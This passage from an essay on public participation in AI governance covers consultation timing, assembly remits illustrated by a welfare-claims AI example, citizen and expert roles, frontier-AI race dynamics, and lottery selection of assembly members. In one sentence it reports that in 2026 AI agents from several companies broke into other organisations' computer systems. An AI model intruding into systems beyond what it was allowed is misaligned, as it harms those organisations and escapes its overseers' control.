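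Canada drew an even larger response relative to its population. The government's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) reports that over 11,300 people took part during October 2025, answering 26 questions on eight themes that officials had chosen. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, objects that a 30-day "sprint" favours people with time and resources. *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a page from the ministry, ISED, reports that 35% of participants came from IT, technology and cybersecurity.

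Canada consulted the public fairly early, before a draft existed. Officials used four AI models to sort the answers and also used AI to analyse the 32 reports from a 28-member expert group. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the official summary with the expert reports and found that the summary left out most of the experts' disagreements. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow AI's use and hurt Canadian firms, but the summary presented trust as an objective that everyone shared. Geist also relied on AI to summarise the reports, so the comparison deserves some caution. If it is accurate, ministers received a list of values without the conflicts between them, which are what a government most needs help with.

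### The argument for asking early

The case for early participation can be set out in three steps:

1. A draft policy already contains a ranking of values.
2. Comments on a draft rarely change that ranking.
3. So people who see only a draft have little influence over which values come first.

Most drafts rank values, whether or not the drafters discussed the ranking. If the welfare agency's draft sets a one-week target and lets the AI system refuse claims, it ranks speed above human responsibility. The draft is unlikely to say this outright, so a claimant may have to work it out from the target and the list of permissions. Some documents avoid ranking anything. Geist complains that the Canadian summary treats every theme as a parallel priority. A strategy written like that leaves the ranking to whoever sets the budget and has to choose between data centres and inspectors. Citizens who comment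 on such a draft aren't too late to influence the ranking, but the draft gives them little to argue with.

There is some evidence that late comments rarely change how a policy ranks its aims, but it is fairly thin. Fourteen of the 18 governments in the 2023 study gave no sign that comments had changed their strategy. But officials can use a comment without acknowledging it, and many commenters never asked for different aims. The study also wasn't designed to compare changes to aims with changes to details. Among the AI strategies, Chile's is the best counterexample, because comments led to new objectives. Adding an objective is easier than demoting one, though. Chile's new objective on personal data commits it to privacy but doesn't settle what should happen when privacy conflicts with growth.

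US standards for organic food are a stronger counterexample. In December 1997 the Department of Agriculture proposed national standards for organic produce that did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge. It received more than 275,000 comments, overwhelmingly hostile, and the final rule in 2000 excluded all three. The public had changed the department's idea of what "organic" was supposed to protect, even though the standards had already been drafted.

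Numbers and unity can't fully explain the organic commenters' influence, since the Americans who wrote about copyright in 2025 were also numerous and nearly unanimous. One difference is that an organic label is worthless if people who buy organic food reject it, so the commenters could defeat the rule's purpose by ignoring the label. The artists had no similar power over a plan for AI dominance. Welfare claimants also lack this power, because they can't take their claims to another agency.

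These cases show that people who come in late can affect the ranking, although advocates sometimes conclude that they cannot. The argument for early participation still lacks evidence that participating early works better than participating late. The studies by Aaronson and colleagues describe what governments did and do not compare the two on the same policy. Uruguay asked about principles before drafting and received almost no response. The main remaining reason to involve people early is that an official gives up much less by changing course before writing a draft, negotiating it with other ministries or announcing it to the press.

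### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is a problem for early participation because it implies that citizens will have the most power over a technology before much is known about its effects.

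NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* covers models that nobody can recall once a developer has released them for download. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may appear only after the release. A citizens' assembly that met before the release would therefore have to guess at the danger, while one that met afterwards could consider restrictions only on later models.

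The dilemma is less severe for uses of AI that people have already lived with. Australians, for example, have experienced a government automating welfare debts. Before the agency drafted anything, an assembly on the welfare system could hear from people who had received a false demand for money.

Early questions also tend to be abstract. Few people can say how much safety they would trade for prosperity, and even a willing respondent may abandon a form with 52 questions, as most did in the American case. A draft gives people something to react to, but so does a described case, such as a claimant who loses two weeks' rent because of a wrong refusal. Describing a case also doesn't commit the agency to a policy.

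Low attention is harder to fix. Before there is a draft, journalists have little to report and campaign groups have nothing to oppose, so an early open call may attract mainly professionals. But more than 9,000 individual Americans responded to the 2025 consultations before any draft existed, because AI companies were already training models on artists' work. Attention seems to depend more on harm than on a policy's stage, and people whom AI hasn't yet affected may stay silent until it does. Organisers can partly address this by inviting people chosen by lottery instead of waiting for volunteers.

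An elected government has some grounds to say that voters have already settled the aims of its policy. Trump, for example, issued the January order days after taking office. It would be odd for an assembly of a hundred people to overrule an election fought on AI. But a vote covers hundreds of questions at once, and somebody who voted for Trump may still want artists to be paid.

### Settling values early and revisiting them

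The usual reply to Collingridge is to settle values early and revisit them on a schedule, since technical facts go out of date faster than values do. The principle "No one should lose income without a person having looked at the case" would still apply if the agency changed its model or supplier. The agency can update its rules as the technology develops, and citizens can return every few years to check whether they still agree with the priority. Some governments already plan for updates. Peru's strategy provides for one every two years, and Malaysia describes its roadmap as a living document, but neither commitment guarantees that the public can reconsider the aims.

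AI may spread too fast for such a timetable. In a talk reported in demnext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, a twelfth of Peru's interval. Chwalisz worries that habits will become fixed while the debate catches up. People used to instant decisions may come to see a caseworker's review as a delay, and a panel that meets two years later will partly be measuring expectations created by the technology. This is as much an argument for the early meeting as against it, because the early record shows what people wanted before they adapted.

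Fast progress in AI can also undermine the reasons behind a priority. Suppose citizens insisted on a human check when caseworkers made fewer mistakes than the AI system, but a year later the system makes fewer. Citizens who wanted the check for accuracy should now change their minds, but those who thought a person ought to answer for a grave decision need not. Officials can't tell which applies unless the citizens recorded their reasons.

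Political priorities can change even faster than the technology. President Biden ordered the review of downloadable models in October 2023, NTIA reported the following July, and Trump revoked the order six months later. Including a review date in a strategy gives little protection against a new government with different aims.

Events as well as dates could trigger reviews. NTIA recommended that the government watch for "leading indicators" of danger in downloadable models, and the same method could help decide when to revisit the values behind a policy. The welfare agency might have to reconvene the citizens if the system's error rate fell below the caseworkers', or if the agency wanted to use the system for a new purpose such as investigating fraud. Someone outside the agency would have to watch for these events, since an agency that likes its system has little reason to look for them.

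### Signs that a process came too late

An outsider can learn a good deal about a consultation by comparing the date the government first stated its aim with the date it asked for views. In the American case of 2025, these were two weeks apart. A signed contract or an approved budget also counts as a statement of aims, as did the French licence for GM maize, which was announced in the same press release as the public debate.

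The wording of the questions also shows what is still open to change. An agency that asks how it should notify claimants about an AI decision has already decided that AI will make decisions. If no answer on the form would lead the agency to drop the system or put a different value first, it is consulting the public only on how the policy is drafted.

A short interval between the last comment and the final text also suggests that the comments did not change a policy's aims. Colombia finished its national roadmap six days after the last comment. Officials could read 73 responses in that time, but they could hardly change the roadmap's aims, work out the new costs and get other ministries to agree. A long interval is much weaker evidence that comments had an effect, because a finished document can go unpublished for months.

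The best test is to compare the objectives in the draft with those in the final version. Colombia's final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, while Chile's final strategy included objectives that the draft lacked. If the objectives are unchanged, officials may have already settled them, or nobody may have asked for changes. Outsiders can find out which only if the government has published the comments it received.

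## Choosing the questions citizens should settle

A government can consult people early and still learn nothing about their values. What it learns depends largely on the assembly's remit, which is the question the assembly must answer and the limits on what it may recommend.

Suppose the welfare agency has drafted nothing yet and asks 100 citizens, "Do you support AI in benefits?" If 58 say yes, the agency has learned very little. Some of the 58 may be thinking of a chatbot that helps with forms, and some of the 42 may be thinking of a machine that stops people's rent money. The agency could cite the result in favour of almost any system it wanted to buy. Other wordings would yield more:

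| Question | What the agency would get | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Do you support AI in benefits? | A percentage | Which uses people had in mind |
| What matters to you when AI handles claims? | A list, probably with speed, accuracy, human contact and cost on it | What should give way when these conflict, and whether anyone wants the system |
| Should a caseworker check every refusal? | Probably a large majority for yes | How much delay or money the check is worth |
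| When speed, accuracy, human contact and cost conflict, which should give way, how far and why? | A value priority, with reasons | How to write the rules |

Advocates of participation often favour open questions. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wants AI companies to ask their users what the technology should do for them and what it should never do. These questions elicit people's values, but people can answer them without noticing that two of their wishes conflict.

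### Putting figures to a conflict

The agency can illustrate the conflict by showing members what each choice would involve. Suppose 10,000 people claim each month. The AI system costs £50,000 a month and approves 7,500 of the claims, all correctly. It marks the other 2,500 for refusal, but 500 of those people are eligible. A caseworker's time costs £30 an hour.

| Option | Wait for the 7,500 | Wait for the 2,500 | Wrongful refusals a month | Monthly cost |
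|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every claim | 1 day | 1 day | 500 | £50,000 |
| A caseworker spends an hour on the file before any refusal | 1 day | 2 weeks | 200 | £125,000 |
| A caseworker spends two hours, including a talk with the claimant | 1 day | 4 weeks | 100 | £200,000 |
| Caseworkers decide every claim without AI, at an hour each | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 150 | £300,000 |

Having a caseworker read the files costs £75,000 and prevents 300 wrongful refusals, at £250 each. Adding a conversation costs another £75,000 but prevents only 100 more, at £750 each. It also delays payment by two weeks for the 300 eligible people whom the file check alone would have saved from refusal.

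Leaving AI out altogether is the slowest and most expensive option, and it produces more mistakes than the conversation does. Anyone who has seen the table and still prefers this option must value dealing with a person, or keeping machines out of such decisions, for its own sake. An agency that looked only at error rates would mistake this legitimate preference for confusion.

The remit could then read:

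> The agency has not decided whether to use AI. Claimants want quick payment, few wrongful refusals and a person to talk to, and taxpayers want low costs. When these conflict, which should give way, how far, and why? You may recommend that the agency use no AI, but not that it abolish appeals or treat claimants worse because of their race, sex or disability.

Members might reply that the agency should spend up to £500 to prevent each wrongful refusal and beyond that should put speed first, because most claimants have rent due within the month. This answer rules out both letting the AI decide alone and the compulsory conversation. The agency can still apply it when the figures change. If a better model marked the same number of claims but only 250 of those people were eligible, a file check that caught the same proportion of mistakes would cost £500 for each one, which is just within the limit.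 Some members will refuse to put any price on a wrongful refusal, and the agency can use that answer too, provided they have seen how much it would cost to prevent them.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

In this exercise, specialists estimate what each option would do and citizens decide how to value those results. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Christiano defends a similar division of labour for democracy as a whole, arguing that citizens should choose society's aims and the rest of the state should work out how to achieve them. These aims include procedural values, such as rights, and trade-offs between values. Citizens' choices must also be specific enough to guide policy. "Human contact matters" would be too vague, because an agency could satisfy it by opening a phone line.

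The argument rests on a difference in expertise. Most people accept that some economists and engineers know more than they do about a policy's effects, but there is no such agreement about who knows best what a society should aim for. Christiano concedes that some people probably think better about aims than others, but in a society with many moral outlooks, nobody can identify them in a way that everyone else could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy, which Christiano co-wrote, adds that people develop a deep understanding of values and of their own interests in everyday life.

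The philosopher Philip Kitcher reaches a related position by asking who should decide what scientists study. According to Brown, in *Science in a Democratic Society*, a review of Kitcher's 2011 book of that name, Kitcher defers to scientists where they have expertise but holds that nobody is an expert on value judgments. He calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what people would choose in an ideal conversation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* sets out an earlier version as a sequence:

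1. Deliberators learn about the subject and about each other's wishes, then say which problems they want to solve and how much each one matters.
2. Impartial experts estimate the chances of achieving those results.
3. A disinterested arbitrator uses both to draw up several possible agendas.
4. The deliberators vote for the agenda that best reflects what the community wants.

For Kitcher, these meetings need not take place, as long as real decisions match the ones they would have produced. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) replies that neither the usual arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own give us a reason to adopt an imaginary deliberation as the standard. The standard also has a practical problem, because officials can easily believe that an ideal public would have agreed with them. The sequence is more useful as a timetable for meetings of real people, and the welfare exercise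 follows it fairly closely.

### Learning what you want from what it costs

The main objection to this division is that people work out what they want partly by seeing what they would have to do or give up to get it. The American philosopher John Dewey made this point throughout his work. In an essay published after his death, Dewey (1964) describes the aim that guides an action as an idea formed from the means most likely to achieve it. For example, someone planning a house changes their picture of it to suit the budget and the site.

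An assembly member may arrive convinced that a person should decide every claim. After learning that this would leave everyone without money for five weeks, the member may realise that they object to a machine refusing claims but not to it approving them. The member's aim has then changed, as well as the means of achieving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey treated value judgments as tools that people should revise after seeing the results of acting on them.

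Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, uses this idea to criticize Kitcher, who tends to assume that the ends are already given, such as meeting everyone's basic needs. Kitcher would bring citizen juries behind the scenes of science, mainly so that they can explain it to their communities and report back. Richardson objects that people who are supposed to deliberate about ends need the power to decide something important.

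Values also enter the experts' half of the work. Brown's review recounts Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The engineers who tune the welfare system face this problem daily. If they set it to flag claims more readily, it will stop more false claims but also wrongly mark more honest claimants for refusal. An engineer who calls the system "accurate enough" has decided how many wrongful refusals to accept for each false claim it stops.

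These are good reasons to reject a single handover, in which citizens list their values and never see the experts again, but weaker reasons to reject the division itself, because an assembly can revisit its choices with experts. Members could give a provisional ranking, see what it would sacrifice, revise it, and later check whether the draft rules reflect what they meant. Christiano allows for something like this, and calls the choice of aims on its own "incomplete". Citizens also need reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing their aims, and they may rethink those aims once they see the society that results. Under this version of the division, citizens have the final say on what should give way, and experts have the final say on what will probably happen.

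Working in rounds gives experts more opportunities to steer citizens. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) reports that members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate sometimes felt that experts were directing them, particularly when the advice conflicted with citizens' priorities. Such advice may still be correct. Members can better judge whether it is after hearing from two experts who disagree, and they should be able to ask for figures on an option that no expert has proposed.

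### Whether the public knows enough

Even a well-divided task may be too much for people who know little about AI or politics. Christiano cites decades of American surveys in which 30% to 60% of people got basic political questions wrong. The economist Anthony Downs, like Olson, pointed out that one person's voice changes little. By one common estimate, a voter has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election.

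Christiano replies that people do just as badly on surveys about what is in their food or how tax law works, yet most of them eat and pay tax without disaster because they rely on others who know. So the question is whether voters have reliable people to turn to. He also notes that groups that gain the vote tend to do better afterwards. The economic historian Gavin Wright found that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought school funding and other public money back to Black and poor white Southerners. These voters evidently knew enough to promote their interests, even if they might have failed a civics quiz.

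Downs's explanation also applies much less to a citizens' assembly. Someone who is one of 100 members, and is paid to attend as the French members were, has a decent chance of affecting the result and has time to study.

Ter-Minassian also sets out the case for leaving AI to experts, which is that scientists don't settle facts by majority vote, that popular accounts of AI swing between doom and hype, and that epidemiologists' advice rightly took precedence over public opinion in the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic example only partly supports this case, because epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but their training didn't equip them to decide how much schooling children should lose to prevent those deaths.

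The objection still holds for disputed facts. If one specialist says the welfare system wrongly flags 500 people and another says 1,500, members won't be able to tell who is right after a few weekends of study. But they can say what they would want in each case, so an organiser who expects such a dispute should ask for both answers.

### Four jobs an assembly might do

In August 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, divided AI governance into four tasks and asked which of them suit an assembly. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, gives citizens the first and the last:

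| Task | Who should do it | Xiyue's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State values and acceptable risk | Citizens | It calls for judgments about common purposes, and slow discussion helps |
| Diagnose a technical incident | Specialists | It is urgent, needs narrow expertise and may involve dangerous information |
| Choose an emergency response | Officials, within bounds that citizens helped to set beforehand | It is urgent, but public power still needs limits the public has accepted |
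| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Citizens | They can compare what was done with shared norms |

Xiyue uses the French climate convention as an example of citizens stating values, but it is not a very good one. According to Ter-Minassian, the government gave the 150 members a fixed target of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked for measures that would achieve it with regard to social justice. The members did weigh who should bear the burden, but the government had already chosen the main aim, and the members produced 149 proposals about means. This is nearly the reverse of Christiano's division. The convention is better evidence that ordinary people can handle technical detail, and it suggests that Xiyue may underestimate citizens' abilities.

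There is still a strong case for leaving diagnosis to specialists. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, and someone had to work out within hours or days what the agents had done. But deciding which events count as incidents is partly a value judgment. If the welfare agency records an incident only when the system crashes, 500 wrongful refusals a month will never appear in its log. Citizens could define which events must be investigated and leave the investigation to specialists.

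Setting limits on emergency action in advance is a sensible compromise. An assembly might allow the agency to switch the AI system off without notice but forbid it to suspend payments while engineers look for the fault. But nobody can list every emergency, and an official under pressure may call an ordinary backlog an emergency. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, argues that citizen panels can reconvene very quickly, and proposes a standing jury for safety review. A panel is unlikely to meet fast enough to choose the first response to a break-in, but it could meet within a couple of weeks to decide whether emergency measures should continue. Emergency powers could therefore expire unless citizens renew them.

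Review is harder than Xiyue suggests, because citizens need to know what went wrong and what officials knew at the time to judge whether they acted legitimately. If that information was too dangerous to give citizens during the incident, some of it may still be too dangerous a year later, and often only the agency under review will have it. Citizens would then have to rely on the agency's own account to judge it. The division therefore needs an independent investigator with full access who can report to the assembly without publishing the dangerous details.

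### Setting the pace of frontier AI

The hardest test of the division is a proposal to let citizens help decide how fast companies develop the most capable AI. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Patel and Wilson (2025) had already written, in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, that organisers were setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject.

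Landemore and Tang start by noting that the heads of leading AI companies said in September 2026 that they favoured slowing down, yet the race continued. They see a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials cite China as the reason to avoid binding rules at home.

People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think AI is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag and settles for a hare only after losing trust in the others.

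Some made-up payoffs show why the difference matters. Each number is what one country gains:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, or when *p* is above two-thirds. A country that is 50% sure its rival will slow down will therefore race, but it will slow down once it is 80% sure, so it needs reassurance more than it needs a world government to force it.

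Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which helps with verification. But evaluators whom the companies engage to apply the companies' own risk thresholds won't convince a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that belonged to neither side would be a better witness.

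The argument depends heavily on racing alone being worth 3. If it were worth 5, racing would be worth 3*p* + 2 on average, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a country would race even if it were certain what its rival would do. Landemore and Tang value a lone lead less than a shared slowdown because they think a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump apparently disagrees. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Reassurance from a witness would not persuade a government to slow down if it wants to win more than it fears being left behind.

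Whether a lead is worth 3 or 5 depends mostly on how dangerous fast development is, and a lottery-selected assembly has no special insight into that. Several other questions about pace are also factual. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies say the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time, while others fear that it would, and people with the same values could disagree about this.

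The question of values is how much danger to accept for how much benefit, and who should bear the danger. Executives already make this judgment. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to decide this. The objection about authority seems right to me, but Austin also claims that the vast majority would reject the trade, and the polls in the article don't establish that. They found that 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63% favour a pause until safeguards are in place, but neither figure measures which benefits people would give up.

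A global assembly should be asked how small the risk of a catastrophe must be before a company may train a much stronger model, how many years of delay in new medicines members would accept to reduce that risk, and who should get the benefit of the doubt when experts disagree. If it were asked "How fast should AI develop?" instead, members would have to guess at the facts. Specialists could compare their own estimates with the assembly's answers to the three narrower questions. If they couldn't agree on the risk even roughly, the decision would depend mostly on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

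### What a remit should put off limits

Some choices should be closed to citizens however well they deliberate. Christiano would not let them choose values that conflict with those underlying democracy, which also support basic liberal rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains that democracy is a way of publicly treating people as equals when they disagree, so a majority that abolished a minority's democratic or basic civil rights would lose its claim to obedience.

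The welfare remit forbids members to treat claimants worse because of their race, sex or disability. Suppose the AI system makes most of its mistakes with disabled people, whose records are unusual, and an assembly with few disabled members still votes to prioritise speed. Without this limit, that vote would count as the will of the public. The limit would require members to find a way to protect disabled claimants from the errors, such as sending unusual records straight to a caseworker.

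Rights leave some questions open because people disagree about what those rights require, such as whether a right to appeal includes a right to be paid during the appeal. An assembly can usefully discuss how generous a right should be above the minimum that courts enforce.

Decisions can also wrong people outside the country. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of an unjust war, which a majority cannot make acceptable by voting for it. Similarly, a national assembly that accepted a high risk of an AI catastrophe would also be accepting it for foreigners, who had no vote. This is a serious argument for making the assembly on the pace of AI development global, or at least for requiring a national one to take foreign deaths into account.

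Agencies also have more ordinary limits, such as budgets and existing statutes. These can be reasonable, but an agency can also hide its aims among them. "The agency will use AI" looks like a practical constraint when listed next to a spending cap, although accepting it would settle most of what members came to discuss. A commissioning body should state whether each limit comes from rights, law or its own preference, and members should be free to criticise the last kind.

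### Who controls the question

Whoever writes the remit can influence the answer without lying. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Each pollster worded the question differently, though differences in timing and samples may explain some of the gap. An assembly has time to notice slanted wording, but its members can't easily consider an option that nobody has mentioned. The mothers in Arnstein's example asked for playgrounds without knowing what other options they had.

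Choosing the topic sometimes gives an organizer power over a consultation. Landemore recounts that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held online deliberations on harassment in its virtual worlds and later on topics such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. These are real questions about values, but a company can ask them safely because no likely answer would threaten its business. Landemore wants AI companies to start a worldwide consultation, with the United Nations making sure that they don't end up controlling it. If the companies also write the questions, the United Nations may get involved too late to prevent that.

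Even a fair list of options leaves room for control, since the order of votes can decide the winner. Suppose 99 members divide equally into three groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first | AI decides | File check | No AI |
| Cautious | File check | No AI | AI decides |
| Human contact first | No AI | AI decides | File check |

The members who put human contact first dislike the file check because they expect a hurried caseworker to approve whatever the machine proposes. In a vote between letting the AI decide and the file check, AI wins by 66 to 33. The file check beats having no AI by the same margin, and having no AI beats letting the AI decide. Each option loses to one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes, even though the members' opinions stay the same. If the chair first holds a vote between AI and the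 file check, and then puts the winner against having no AI, no AI wins. If the chair starts with the file check against no AI, AI wins. If the chair starts with AI against no AI, the file check wins.

Christiano accepts such cycles because he thinks democracy exists to give people equal power, not to discover a single collective will. In his view, citizens only have to deal with cycles on equal terms. But that requires the members, not the chair, to control the order of voting. Kitcher's sequence has a similar weakness because it depends on the arbitrator who draws up the agendas. Kitcher stipulates that the arbitrator is disinterested, but a real agency would have to find such a person.

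The agency can give up some of this power with fairly little effort. It can have people who disagree about AI write the remit together, then test it on a dozen claimants and taxpayers to see which answers it makes hard to give. It can publish the drafts it rejected. At the first meeting, it can let members add options and propose changes to the question, and reply in writing if it refuses one. Members who have heard from claimants may well ask why payments take weeks, and whether the agency could pay people while it checks.

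## Choosing who takes part

Even a fair question can get a skewed answer if the people discussing it are unrepresentative. Canada's open consultation on AI, for instance, drew heavily on people from the technology sector. Citizens' assemblies try to avoid this by choosing members by lottery, a method called sortition. DemocracyNext's *Impact Report 2025* counts more than 700 assemblies since British Columbia held the first modern one in 2004.

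### Two lotteries

In theory the welfare agency could draw 60 names from the whole population and have its assembly. In practice nearly all of those people would decline. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, put typical response rates at 2% to 5%. Organisers therefore work in three steps:

1. They invite thousands of people at random.
2. People who are willing to serve reply, giving their age, sex, education and anything else the organisers want to balance. These volunteers form the pool.
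3. The organisers draw the members from the pool at random, within quotas.

Organisers first have to choose how to find people to invite. German municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers there have to pick towns before they can pick residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) weighs dealing with as few towns as possible against sending letters to each town in proportion to its size, since the two aims can conflict. French organisers dial random telephone numbers instead.

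Suppose the agency invites 10,000 people, of whom 30% are graduates, and that 6% of the graduates and 2% of the others volunteer.

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteer | 180 | 140 |
| Expected members if the agency draws 60 without quotas | 34 | 26 |
| Members with quotas | 18 | 42 |
| A volunteer's chance of selection, with quotas | 10% | 30% |
| An invited person's chance of selection, with quotas | 0.6% | 0.6% |

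Without quotas, graduates would take more than half the seats. Quotas reduce their share to 30%, but a graduate who volunteers is then only a third as likely to be selected as any other volunteer. Because graduates are also three times as likely to volunteer, both groups have the same overall chance of getting a seat, as the last row shows. A graduate who is keen to serve may still find the quotas unfair.

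Unequal chances also give people a reason to lie. A graduate who hides their degree triples their chance of a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) lists resistance to manipulation as one advantage of a simple lottery, and aims to preserve as much of it as possible by keeping chances close to equal.

### Evening out the chances

With only one quota, the agency could hold separate draws for graduates and others. But the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied each balanced four to eight categories, and finding any group that meets so many quotas is a hard computing problem. Older programs added members one at a time and avoided people who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later. They usually found a valid group but didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

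Flanigan and colleagues ran one such program, formerly used by the Sortition Foundation in Britain, 10,000 times on data from each of ten assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance. The people with almost no chance tended to have several traits that were common among volunteers. The same kinds of people were probably affected each time, so the program may have been excluding them from assemblies altogether.

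A tiny example shows how to do better. An assembly has two seats, and its quotas require one woman and one man, one of them a graduate and the other not. Six people volunteer:

| | Graduate | Not a graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Ana | Bea, Cat |
| Men | Dan, Ed | Finn |

Ana can serve only with Finn, while Bea and Cat can each serve with either Dan or Ed, so there are five valid pairs. If the organisers pick a pair at random, with equal chances, Ana and Finn each have a 20% chance of serving and the other four people each have a 40% chance. If they give Ana and Finn's pair a one-in-three chance and each other pair a one-in-six chance, all six people have a one-in-three chance.

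Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, does this for large pools. It gives each panel on a list of valid panels a probability of being drawn, making the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Listing every valid panel would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a few and keeps adding the panel that would improve fairness most until no addition helps. The organisers then draw one panel using those probabilities. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. In Michigan, organisers held the final draw live. They numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew three digits with lottery machines. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the panels included them.

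Even if everyone has an equal chance of selection, some people may never be able to serve together. In the small example, the organisers could use only three pairs (Ana with Finn, Bea with Dan, Cat with Ed), each with a one-in-three chance. Everyone's chance would stay the same, but Bea could never serve with Ed. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) argue that LEXIMIN has this drawback on a larger scale because it spreads the draw over rather few panels. Their method spreads the draw as widely as the quotas allow. In tests on past assemblies, this produced more varied combinations of traits. When they removed one category, such as age, from the quotas, their panels were also more likely to meet that category's quotas by chance.

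The simplest version of the method gives every valid panel an equal chance, which would leave Ana and Finn with a 20% chance of selection. A second version takes a target chance for each person and randomises as much as those targets allow. The second seems better to me for an assembly on values, since it keeps individual fairness and loses little.

### What quotas leave out

Selection algorithms can only choose among volunteers, and volunteers for an assembly on AI are probably more interested in AI than their neighbours are. Suppose half the people invited use AI every week, and 4.5% of these weekly users volunteer, compared with 1.5% of the others. Three-quarters of the volunteers will then be weekly users. If that share is the same among graduates and non-graduates, a quota on education won't change it, and an assembly of 60 will have about 45 weekly users, where 30 would match the population.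 More randomness in the second lottery won't help, because a random draw from the volunteers will tend to have the same share of weekly users.

The agency could also ask volunteers how often they use AI and set a quota for that, provided it has reliable figures for the population. But people who never use AI and still give up several weekends to discuss it may be unusual in another way, perhaps in how much they detest it. If so, the quota would match the group to the population on AI use but make it more hostile to AI than the population is.

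Quotas can also miss combinations of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that the right number of women and the right number of young people don't guarantee the right number of young women. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and ten regions make 240 combinations, but there are only 60 seats. Organisers can instead set quotas for the few combinations that matter most to the question. In the welfare case, these might include disabled people living alone, who have nobody at home to help them appeal.

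It is often better to get more people to volunteer in the first place. If pay and childcare raised the response rate among non-graduates from 2% to 4%, the pool would contain 280 of them instead of 140. Each would have a 15% chance of selection, much closer to the graduates' 10%. The 42 non-graduates on the assembly would also come from a wider group than the few who can afford to take part unpaid. The agency would have to make sure the pay didn't count as income, or claimants could lose benefits by serving.

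Language can exclude people before the meetings begin, since an interpreter there can't help someone who couldn't read the invitation. Distrust of AI tools is a newer problem. An organiser may want to use AI to transcribe and summarise the discussions, much as Canadian officials used it to sort written answers. Some people who distrust AI will refuse to have their words recorded that way, and an assembly on AI needs to include them. Human note-takers cost more, but the invitation could promise them to anyone who asks.

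These measures have limits. A contribution to GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, a debate among scholars about a permanent European assembly, warns that wealthier and better-educated people may still be more willing to serve and may have more influence over the other participants.

### A lottery, an open call or the people affected

An open call excludes nobody who hears about it, and it can bring in arguments or grievances the organisers had not thought of. It can also show how strongly people feel, as it did when the American artists wrote about copyright. But it is a poor way to learn how a population would rank its values, because the people who reply are seldom typical, as the consultations on national AI strategies showed.

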